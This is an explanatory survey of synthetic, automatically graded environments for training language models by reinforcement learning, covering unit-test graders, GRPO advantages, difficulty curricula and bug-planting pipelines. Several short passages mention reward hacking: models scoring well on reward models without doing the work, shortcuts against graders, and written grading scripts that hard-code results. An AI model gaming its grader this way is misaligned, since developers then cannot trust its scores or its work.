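# Automatically graded synthetic environments for training language models by reinforcement learning: unit tests, model graders and human graders

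## What an automatically graded environment is and how a model learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of large language models (the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants) use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The model attempts a task in a constructed setting, called the environment. A grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The environment is synthetic to the extent that programs or language models produced it, and automatically graded if no person has to look at each attempt. Training can then run to millions of attempts, and tasks with reliable graders become the scarce resource.

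### One repository, one failing test

Software repair is a clear example. Suppose a date library has a bug that makes it return 1 March when given 29 February 2024. A user reports the bug, and a maintainer fixes it and adds a unit test, a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. This test inputs 29 February 2024 and checks that the same date comes back. It fails on the old code and passes on the new. Restoring the repository to its state just before the fix creates a training task, with the test as the grader.

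*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real cases of this kind from 12 popular Python repositories to measure models, but laboratories now train models on tasks of the same form. The task is an instruction together with its grader. In SWE-bench, the instruction is the user's report, which averages 195 words. The state is everything that the model's actions can change: the source files (on average about 3,000 files with 438,000 lines), the installed packages and any running programs. The tools are the actions open to the model. In the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the model can read logs, run tests, edit files and submit a patch, which is a list of line changes. All this happens inside a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that the trainer can throw away afterwards.

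When the attempt is over, the grader applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one is a "fail-to-pass" test like the one for the leap day. A median of 51 others check that what worked before still works. Without them, a patch that returned 29 February for every input would pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The maintainer's repair, known as the reference solution or gold patch, shows that the tests can be passed, but the model does not have to reproduce it.

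The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same parts in the standard mathematical form, a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a function that determines what the model observes, and a discount on later rewards. "Partially observable" means that the model sees only what its commands print, not the whole state, so it must use actions to find the bug before it can repair anything.

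Automatically graded environments can also pose tasks other than coding. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. The tools are functions that query a database, such as one that lists the hotels in a city, and the grader is a Python function that checks a proposed itinerary. Finding an itinerary that meets every condition takes a long search, but checking one is quick. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same difference between finding and checking, which it illustrates with Sudoku, and pairs each question with a checking program instead of an answer. This format suits problems with many right answers, as trip planning usually has.

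The term "environment" has no settled meaning. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at laboratories and environment-building startups for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that some people use it for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. In older reinforcement-learning usage, the environment includes the reward, and a task is only a starting state. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead defines a task as a triplet of problem, environment and "verification system", meaning the grader. Counts of environments therefore need careful interpretation, because the number of tasks in each one varies. The 1,827 synthesized environments behind DeepSeek-V3.2 contain 4,417 tasks in total, while an imitation of a spreadsheet program may contain hundreds and a code repository often contains one.

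### From scores to a changed model

The model attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, starts from a fresh copy of the environment. Rollouts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The grader scores every rollout. The algorithm then changes the model slightly, making rollouts that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The updated model goes on to other tasks. For R1-Zero, the experimental model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

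DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every rollout a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. If two of eight attempts at the leap-day bug pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes lie 0.75 from the mean and the six failures 0.25, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failing one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight numbers sum to zero, and training pushes each pass up more strongly than it pushes each failure down.

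Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not the token helped the attempt succeed. If a successful attempt spent its first ten commands in the wrong file, those commands also get +1.73, and only comparison over many rollouts can average out such accidents. To keep each update small, the algorithm clips changes in probability beyond a set ratio, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

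Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second neural network to predict how well an attempt will score, and Li and colleagues point to the memory and computation this takes. GRPO uses the group mean instead, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often needs far more samples per prompt, because an attempt's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. For groups of eight with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages are as follows.

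| Rollouts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task does not change the weights. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, a task's update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the passing rollouts and that of the failing ones. Other things equal, the update is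 largest when half the rollouts pass.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model passes a task with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, all eight rollouts in a group have the same result about two times in three. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates from a small Llama model, and calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight rollouts and 17% with 64. These figures are for a fixed model. During training, the share changes because the number of tasks that the model always passes grows as it improves.

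*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with the waste by sampling more tasks than a batch needs and discarding the unanimous groups. Adding this filter took a 32-billion-parameter model from 42 to 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was the largest gain from any of the recipe's five changes, but the filter was added last, so part of the gain may depend on the other four. Builders can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty beforehand, which avoids generating rollouts only to discard them.

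Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division doesn't change which rollouts in a group get a positive advantage and which get a negative one, but it does change how much each task counts relative to the others. It gives more weight to tasks that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts pass. For example, the only passing rollout in a group of eight gets +2.65. The textbook lists this as a bias, but it helped in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, where the solve rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. That result may not carry over to language models, because each simulated problem had a single parameter of its own, whereas a language model shares its weights across all tasks. DeepSeek itself had dropped the division by the time of *DeepSeek-V3.2*, where the advantage is the reward minus the mean.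 With that formula, the leap-day rollouts would get +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail.

### Who or what gives the score

A program, a language model or a person has to produce the reward. The costs and speeds below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates based on the work that one grade takes, not measurements.

| Grader | Cost per grade | Speed | What it can judge | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
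| Program | Computer time, usually the cheapest | Under a second to compare two numbers, minutes for a large test suite | Anything that someone can write down as an exact check | Ignores whatever the check leaves out; fails good work over details that do not matter |
| Language model | One or more calls to a model | Seconds to minutes | Open-ended work such as a report or a plan | Misses mistakes; favours answers that look good |
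| Person | Wages, sometimes an expert's | Minutes to hours | Anything the person understands, including taste | Tires, disagrees with other graders, skips what takes long to check |

Grading programs include unit tests, comparisons with a known answer, and end-state checks, which inspect the files or database that a rollout leaves behind. Before a language model can grade, developers must prompt it or train it further until it uses its ability to judge work. The result is called an elicited model, and it often scores work against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria.

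Laboratories combine different kinds of grader. DeepSeek graded R1-Zero's mathematics and code with programs. It did not use neural reward models (networks trained to output a score) for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the work. No program existed to grade helpfulness in general conversation, so *DeepSeek-R1* used reward models for it, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

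A grader can accept a wrong attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. A patch that adds a special case for 29 February 2024 and leaves 2028 broken would be a false positive, because it would pass the maintainer's test. If the test also required an exact error message that wasn't in the user's report, it could reject a correct repair, which would be a false negative. Some SWE-bench tests were too strict in this way. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that OpenAI had 93 professional developers look for unsuitable tests and vague issue descriptions, then released a subset of 500 cases that had passed their inspection.

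A single grading error can have a large effect on training. When all eight rollouts are wrong, a correct grader causes no update. If the grader wrongly accepts one of them, that rollout gets +2.65, and the task trains the model only toward that wrong answer. If the grader rejects one of the two good repairs in the leap-day group, that repair drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the algorithm makes a correct solution less likely.

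### From human preferences to agent environments

The first graders of this kind were people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced the usual reward signal with a person who picked the better of two short stretches of behaviour, in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors ranked the model's outputs, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the language model to score well on those predictions. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. However, because the reward model learned which answers the contractors liked, it can give a high score to a wrong answer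 that people would like.

In mathematics and code, models could be rewarded for correct answers. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, which averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish the details, but DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition, with rewards only for a correct answer and for the required format.

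Next were agent environments, in which the model acts over many steps instead of writing one answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 50,000 search tasks, 25,000 code-repair tasks and 6,000 code-interpreter tasks, all with real tools, as well as the 4,417 general tasks in fully synthetic settings. The range of environments widened in 2026. Keye-VL-2.0 was trained on more than 150 families of simulated software interfaces, and the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that run across several environments, along with machine-learning experiments and scientific software.

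Training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took millions of containers and similar sandboxes running at once. DeepSeek used no new algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage and credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to the scale, diversity and checkability of its synthesized tasks and environments. This is the company's judgement of its own pipeline. It is plausible for that stage, but the release also had a new base model, which must account for some of what the finished system can do.

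## Generating reasoning problems with programs that check the answers

In the simplest synthetic environments, the model reads a question and writes an answer, without files, tools or a simulated application. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines such an environment as a text template with gaps, a short program (the generator) that fills the gaps at random, and another (the checker) that scores the answer. A whole number, the difficulty level, sets how hard each problem is. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. The generator can produce as many problems as training can use.

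### Finding a path and checking one

One of their environments asks for a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network of one-way links that visits every point exactly once. At level *d* the network has *d* + 3 points, so at level 2 it has five, numbered 0 to 4. The generator guarantees at least one answer by shuffling the points, say into 2, 0, 4, 1, 3, and linking each one to the next: 2→0, 0→4, 4→1 and 1→3. It then adds more links at random, say 0→1, 2→4 and 3→0, and the question lists all seven.

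Suppose the model answers 2, 4, 1, 3, 0. The checker confirms that each point appears once and that the links 2→4, 4→1, 1→3 and 3→0 all exist. The answer gets full marks even though it differs from the path the generator planted, because the checker doesn't use that path. A grader that compared answers with a stored one would have rejected this correct answer, which is a false negative.

Checking a path through *N* points takes *N* − 1 look-ups. Finding one by trial means trying up to 120 orders for five points and up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Better methods need far fewer steps, but the problem is NP-complete, one of a class of problems whose answers are quick to check but for which nobody knows a general solving method that stays fast as the problems grow.

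Integration offers a similar shortcut. The generator builds a random function and differentiates it, which is a mechanical procedure, and the model has to recover the original. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the function in the question, so no program has to integrate. Sorting, by contrast, is almost as easy for a program as checking that a list is sorted, so the checker sorts the list itself. The task is still useful because the model, unlike the environment, can't run code. Zeng and colleagues compare it to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when calculators exist, because the aim is to teach the reasoning.

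Some of these checkers give partial credit. In the path environment, an unreadable answer scores −1 and one that repeats or omits a point scores −0.5. Any other answer scores (*x* / (*N* − 1))⁵, where *x* is the number of its links that exist. The answer 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 has three real links out of four and scores 0.75⁵, or 0.24. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends partial credit as one remedy for groups in which every rollout fails, because the failed rollouts can then receive different scores. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can exaggerate the value of a near miss. If seven rollouts repeat a point and the eighth gets three links right, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a correct path would have received in its place.

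### Writing environments by hand

Zeng and colleagues wrote the 400 environments in RLVE-Gym by hand. They drew on logic puzzles, optimisation, standard algorithms, mathematical operations, NP-complete problems and programming contests, which supplied a considerable portion. In the contest problems, the model has to work out the output by reasoning instead of writing a program to compute it, as a contestant would. To make the difficulty levels meaningful, Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that solving a harder problem includes solving the easier ones. They relied on their own expertise to guard against faulty environments.

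They first trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after over 20,000 hours of reinforcement learning on H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips). About 1,100 further hours on the 400 environments raised its average on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Training it instead for another 3,600 hours on its original 136,000 problems raised the average by only 0.49 points. The model had already stopped improving on those problems, so other new problems might also have helped.

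A second experiment makes a fairer comparison. Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not been trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning, and trained two copies in the same way, one on RLVE-Gym and the other on DeepMath-103K, a collection of some 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. The copy trained on RLVE-Gym gained about 2 points more. Zeng and colleagues consider their own approach far cheaper, though they say it took substantial human effort.

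One attempt to have language models write the problems and the programs resulted in ambiguous questions, generators that produced invalid or repetitive problems, and checkers that failed on unexpected answers. The models often struggled to invent problems that are easier to check than to solve.

### Letting a language model write both programs

He and colleagues made this work by generating many environments and discarding about half. They showed the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet problems from two reasoning benchmarks and asked it for related topics, then added computer science topics by hand, for about 100 topics in total. For each topic, Claude wrote eight Python environments, each with a generator and a checker.

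Claude then judged each environment. It read the code and required either that the checker work without a reference answer or that the task be easy for a program and hard by hand. Next, it checked sample questions at each level for missing information and loopholes. An environment that failed went back for revision with Claude's comments, and He and colleagues dropped it if it failed again. Lastly, Claude attempted the questions, and He and colleagues kept an environment only if Claude's solve rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose from level 1 to level 5. This removed environments that were trivial or impossible at every level. Of roughly 800 candidates, 418 remained.

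The solve-rate test can't establish that a checker is right. A checker that computes a slightly wrong quantity might pass, because it can also get harder to satisfy as problems grow. A checker that rejects everything would fail the test, but it would do little damage anyway, because He and colleagues trained with DAPO, which discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 16,000 questions from these environments raised its score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks), from 82.3 to 91.4 on GSM8K (school mathematics), and from 9.8 to 14.0 on the 2024 AIME. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, its score rose from 11.2 to 14.3, but always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1. When the prompt includes three worked examples, the original model scores 70.4 on BIG-Bench Hard and the trained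 one 73.2, so the gain shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8. A few examples therefore seem to supply much of what the training added on this benchmark.

He and colleagues also tested whether checkers work better than stored reference answers. They trained one model with the checkers, one with reference answers that Claude had computed by writing and running code, and one with reference answers that Claude had reasoned out in words. The scores on BIG-Bench Hard were 75.2, 74.9 and 68.8. Computing the reference answers with code instead of reasoning them out in words thus raised the score by 6.1 points, while using checkers instead of the computed answers added only 0.3. On the harder benchmark, all three models scored between 14.2 and 14.6.

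### Converting programming-contest problems

Contest problems already come with correct solutions, which can serve as checkers, so *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) only had to add generators. A language model, GLM-4.6, read each problem and recorded which quantities set its size, its output type, and whether each input has exactly one correct output. *SCALER* kept problems whose answer is a unique number, list or string. GLM-4.6 then wrote a function that produces random inputs of a given size. During training, the environment runs a known solution on each new input and compares its output with the answer from the model being trained.

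Two checks guard against bad generators. The breadth check runs several independent solutions on inputs of many sizes and requires them to agree, which exposes malformed inputs and problems with more than one right answer. The depth check generates many inputs of the same size and requires the answers to vary, since otherwise a model could learn to repeat one answer. A search then finds the largest input that fits in the prompt and that a solution can process in time, and the range below it is divided into levels. This process produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 problems and used about 70 million tokens of model output.

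These checks can miss a generator that makes its problem too easy. One generator, as printed in the paper, reduces a contest problem to addition. The problem gives a sequence of numbers, allows the solver to reverse the signs of a stretch at the start and a stretch at the end, and asks for the largest possible sum. The generator draws only positive numbers, so reversing signs never helps and the answer is always the plain sum. Both checks would still pass this environment, because correct solutions would agree and the sums would vary.

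Xu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on their environments and on three alternatives. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training material | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| MATH, 7,500 fixed problems | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath-103K, about 103,000 fixed problems | 39.07 | 51.08 |
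| RLVE-Gym, 400 environments | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER, 2,739 environments | 40.18 | 54.25 |

Training on any of the four gave most of the improvement. The smaller model gained 13.2 points from 7,500 ordinary problems and 14.4 from SCALER. Three SCALER runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.32, so SCALER's lead of about one point over the fixed collections is probably real for that model. The runs had the same number of training steps but used different amounts of computation. For the larger model, SCALER took about 960 H100 hours and MATH about 475, mainly because answers grew much longer with SCALER, averaging 5,427 tokens late in training, compared with 1,877 for MATH. Xu and colleagues attribute the longer answers to harder problems.

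### Choosing the difficulty

A generator can make problems of almost any difficulty, so the builder has to decide which ones to use. The choice matters because a group of *G* rollouts on a problem with pass rate *p* is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a pass rate of 2% with eight rollouts, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.98⁸, or 0.85, so about five groups in six are wasted.

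| Pass rate | No signal with 8 rollouts | No signal with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |

On hard tasks, larger groups are more likely to be useful, but each useful group takes more rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a useful group of eight takes an average of 54 rollouts to get, and a useful group of 64 takes 88. Larger groups do not find successes any faster, because the pass rate per rollout is the same.

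*DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats tasks differently by difficulty, defines medium difficulty as a pass rate between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups give a training signal. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proposes forecasting how often a task's groups will be unanimous, whereas DAPO's filter has to wait for the results. The share of unanimous groups changes as the model learns. *What Broke & Why* therefore advises logging it from the first step, since learning can stop while other measurements still look normal.

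The people Barber and Denain interviewed use rules of thumb that partly agree with this arithmetic. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The second rule can reject tasks that meet the first, since a task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts and an 8% chance in 128. One reason for a minimum is that a task with no successful rollouts may be impossible, unless another annotator has solved it without seeing the answer. The path generator ensures that a solution exists by planting one.

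One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, so that the hardest become learnable as training proceeds, and discarding a task when its success rate reaches about 70%. That limit makes sense because the model has little left to learn from the task, and harder ones would make better use of the computation. Unanimous groups don't explain the limit, because at 70% only 6% of groups of eight are unanimous, and by Bay and Yearick's formula the average update in large groups is still 92% as strong as at 50%.

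### Difficulty that follows the model

In RLVE, each environment starts at difficulty level 0 and keeps its own record of the model's attempts. Once the model has made enough attempts at the current top level, the top level rises by one if at least 90% were correct. Otherwise, the count starts again. New problems come in equal proportions from the top four levels, and the range never moves down.

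Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and on multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered every problem, the share of useful groups fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, learning continued, but a much smaller share of groups was useful than with adaptive difficulty. The adaptive version matched or beat the 0-to-20 version on a test drawn from levels 0 to 20, and it did better on 50 environments held out of training.

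The widest range was a weak baseline because many of its problems were too hard to solve. For example, the length of a list to sort at level *d* is roughly 3 × 1.1^*d*, which gives 20 numbers at level 20 but about 41,000 at level 100. A more realistic comparison used four models trained on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment, and a fixed range of 0 to 20 gave consistently worse results. The same level can be easy in one environment and hard in another, so no single range suits them all.

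The 90% threshold is high by the arithmetic above. Once the range is full, the model has already passed three of the four levels at 90% accuracy, where over 40% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Xu and colleagues instead adjust the difficulty to bring accuracy toward a target. After each step, they change the difficulty by a constant times the difference between the measured accuracy and the target, so it can also fall if the model gets worse. SCALER trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces one when its difficulty has stopped rising over ten steps, or after five steps at zero accuracy or at the top level. The retired environment goes back into the pool because a stronger model may learn from it later. Either replacing the difficulty control with random levels or removing the replacement rule lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's results.

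### Training the designer together with the solver

These methods adjust the difficulty of existing environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to write new ones. One language model alternates between designing environments and solving them. As the designer, it writes a complete environment in Python, often a multi-turn game, and a hint meant to give the key idea but not the answer. As the solver, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it.

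The designer's reward depends partly on the gap between the solver's average scores with and without the hint. In one audio-themed environment, the hint narrowed the range of values worth trying and raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a gap of 0.35. The gap is near zero if the solver has already mastered the environment or if the environment can't be solved, because the hint doesn't help in either case. The gap counts for 40% of the reward. The other 60% is for environments that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time, with less credit outside that range. However, because the hint also states the expected answer format, a question that left out an unusual format could produce a large gap without teaching any reasoning.

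Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with SPADE and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks. The average for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 50.2 to 58.3, while the same model trained on RLVE's environments reached 53.0. SPADE's lead over RLVE was only 1.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The lead was larger at 30 billion parameters partly because RLVE training lowered that model's scores on two AIME competitions by about 4 points each. SPADE's gains averaged 13 points on the four benchmarks made of generated puzzles, which resemble the training games, and 3 points on the four that test mathematics, science and code.

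The self-taught designer easily goes wrong when parts of the system are removed. The full system gives it a new mathematics or science document each time and a memory of earlier environments that left a large gap. Without the documents, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the average reached only 53.5. With the documents but no memory or designer training, the average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's. A fixed set of environments written by the stronger GPT-5.5 gave 53.0, the same as RLVE's handwritten ones. Even in the full system, only about a third of the environments late in training had a pass rate between 20% and 80%.

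### Endless instances of one template

A sorting environment can generate unlimited lists, but the task is always to sort them. Xu and colleagues point out that the problems from one environment share a limited set of templates and ways to fail, so learning can level off once the model has mastered them, even if the lists get longer. He and colleagues varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of questions at about 16,000. The model scored 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard with 400 environments and 40 questions from each, compared with 71.2 with 25 environments and 640 questions from each. The score did not rise steadily with the number of environments, since 100 gave 69.9, but 400 was clearly the best. Zeng and colleagues also found that training on more environments improves performance on unseen ones.

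Joining environments adds variety with little extra work. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) makes the output of one environment the input of another. If a program can determine the correct output of each environment, it can also determine the correct output of the chain. With 400 environments there are up to 160,000 ordered pairs, although in many of them the first environment's output would not be a valid input for the second. Chaining gives a model practice in carrying results through several steps, but each step is still a kind of problem that a person or a model has already written.

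The method also needs an answer that a program can check, so Zeng and colleagues leave out creative writing and long research reports. They add that such tasks lack a clear structure, so there is no obvious way to make them gradually harder, as one can by using a longer list or a larger network in other problems.

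## Building environments for agents that use code, tools and websites

An agent that repairs software or changes a booking needs something to act on, such as files, a database or pages with buttons. This makes its tasks harder to build than a sorting problem, which is only text and can be generated instantly. The builder chooses a source for the material, builds a starting state that every attempt can return to, and gives the model tools. The builder then writes the instruction, attaches a grader, checks that each task can be solved, and discards those that can't. A mistake at any of these steps tends to lower the model's scores, just as a lack of skill does, so builders have to look for mistakes before training starts.

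### Turning a working library into a bug-fixing task

The leap-day bug came from a user's report. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces bugs into working code. Suppose the date library, with the leap-day bug now fixed, is one of its 128 repositories.

They chose their sources from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, keeping those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity). They excluded the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench so that models would not train on the benchmark's code.

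To build the state, a language model gets up to 100 steps to install the library and run its tests using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. A person then spends about seven minutes per repository extracting the correct installation commands, and checks that more than 80% of the existing tests pass. The pipeline saves the result as an image, a frozen copy of the file system that can be used to start any number of identical containers. Resetting the environment means deleting one container and starting another. All tasks from one repository share an image, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that one image per task, as in SWE-bench, would take up 50 to 150 terabytes.

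The model that attempts the task gets the same file-editing and shell tools. Other environments offer different actions, and a shared interface saves the trainer from writing new code to connect to each one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one such interface, OpenEnv. The training program calls "reset" to start an attempt and "step" to submit an action, and gets back an observation and a reward. Some OpenEnv environments also describe their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets agents outside the training system use them.

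Next, the pipeline plants a bug. One method uses a program, with no language model, to parse a function and make a random change. For example, it might delete the condition that gives February a 29th day in leap years. The pipeline then runs the test suite on the damaged library, and the leap-day test, which used to pass, fails. The pipeline discards any change that makes no test fail, because the tests would pass whether or not the bug was repaired. It also discards bugs that make the tests run for more than two minutes.

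A language model then receives the planted change, the code of one failing test and the output of the test run, and writes the instruction as a report in the style of a GitHub user, with a few lines of code that reproduce the fault. The wording can greatly change the difficulty. In a calendar environment from the company Turing, the success rate was about 90% when the task gave the calendar's identifier and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

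The test suite is the grader, as in SWE-bench. A solution certainly exists, because the library passed the tests that now fail before the bug was added.

Yang and colleagues planted bugs in five ways. To compare four of them, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks. For each of the four, they then trained a weaker, 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 507 successful attempts. The last column gives each trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified, the inspected subset of 500 cases.

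| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Tasks kept | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters a function | 40.2% | 15,641 | almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A language model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A language model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
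| A program combines several bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | almost nothing | – |

Rewriting has a low yield partly because the prompt doesn't ask for a bug, and the model often writes the function correctly. Training on tasks from the nearly free method worked about as well as training on tasks from the most expensive one, given the scores' error margins of 1.5 to 1.8 points. Asking the model directly for a bug produced the most tasks, but training on them gave the worst results.

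Many studies of environments train models to imitate successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning, because imitation takes fewer resources. This shows whether the tasks produce useful examples, but it provides less evidence of how well an environment works when a model trains against its grader for thousands of steps and gets a reward for any shortcut it finds.

The collection of 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. That price includes written reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. Reports for the rest, at 2.54¢ each, would add about $1,000 and bring the cost to around 5¢ per task.

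### Taking bugs from a project's history

Planted bugs are easy to produce and control, but they are less varied than real ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted bugs into ten types in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* and found that SWE-smith's were heavily skewed toward simple logic errors, with too few of the mismatches between components that occur in large projects. A project's history contains real bugs and their fixes, but few past changes come with both a user's report and a test, and old versions are often hard to install.

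Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) build the tasks in *R2E-Gym* from commits, the individual changes recorded in a repository's history. They look for tests that fail before a commit and pass after it, and have a model write such tests where none exist. A model also writes each task's issue report using the failing tests, because reports based only on the code change were too generic. This produced 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times as many as existing GitHub issue reports would have allowed. Removing repositories that overlap with SWE-bench left 4,578.

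Generated reports seem to work as well as human-written ones. Models trained to imitate 400 successful attempts scored 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified with generated reports and 28.0% with human-written ones. Yang and colleagues' smaller model had similarly close scores of 7.7% and 7.8%.

Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to 6 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. A language model selected about a million that changed the code substantially. Three agents then installed the software, wrote missing tests and wrote the instructions, leaving about 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. To save computation, the agents built at most ten installations per repository. Every other pull request ran in the installation closest to it in time and was discarded if its tests failed.

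The agent that writes the instruction sees the tests, because a test may call a function that doesn't exist yet, and a correct repair could fail if the instruction doesn't name that function. If a pull request has no useful description, the agent is prompted to "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code change, so the instruction can describe a symptom that nobody has observed. Four doctoral students inspected 100 random tasks and found 94 valid.

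When a task uses a historical bug, the environment may contain the answer. Git, the program that records a project's versions, can hold the later version with the fix, and a single command displays it. Zhao and colleagues therefore delete everything recorded after the starting version. Planted bugs have the opposite problem, because the answer is the version from before the bug was added.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account of filtering. Its agents built 45,320 working environments from about 572,000 pull requests, a yield of 8%, in two weeks on 64 machines. The pipeline runs each candidate's grading script twice. The script must report failure when only the new tests are added, and success when the real fix is added as well. Another agent then reads the logs even if both results are correct, because a language model wrote the script and may have hard-coded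 a result instead of writing a real test.

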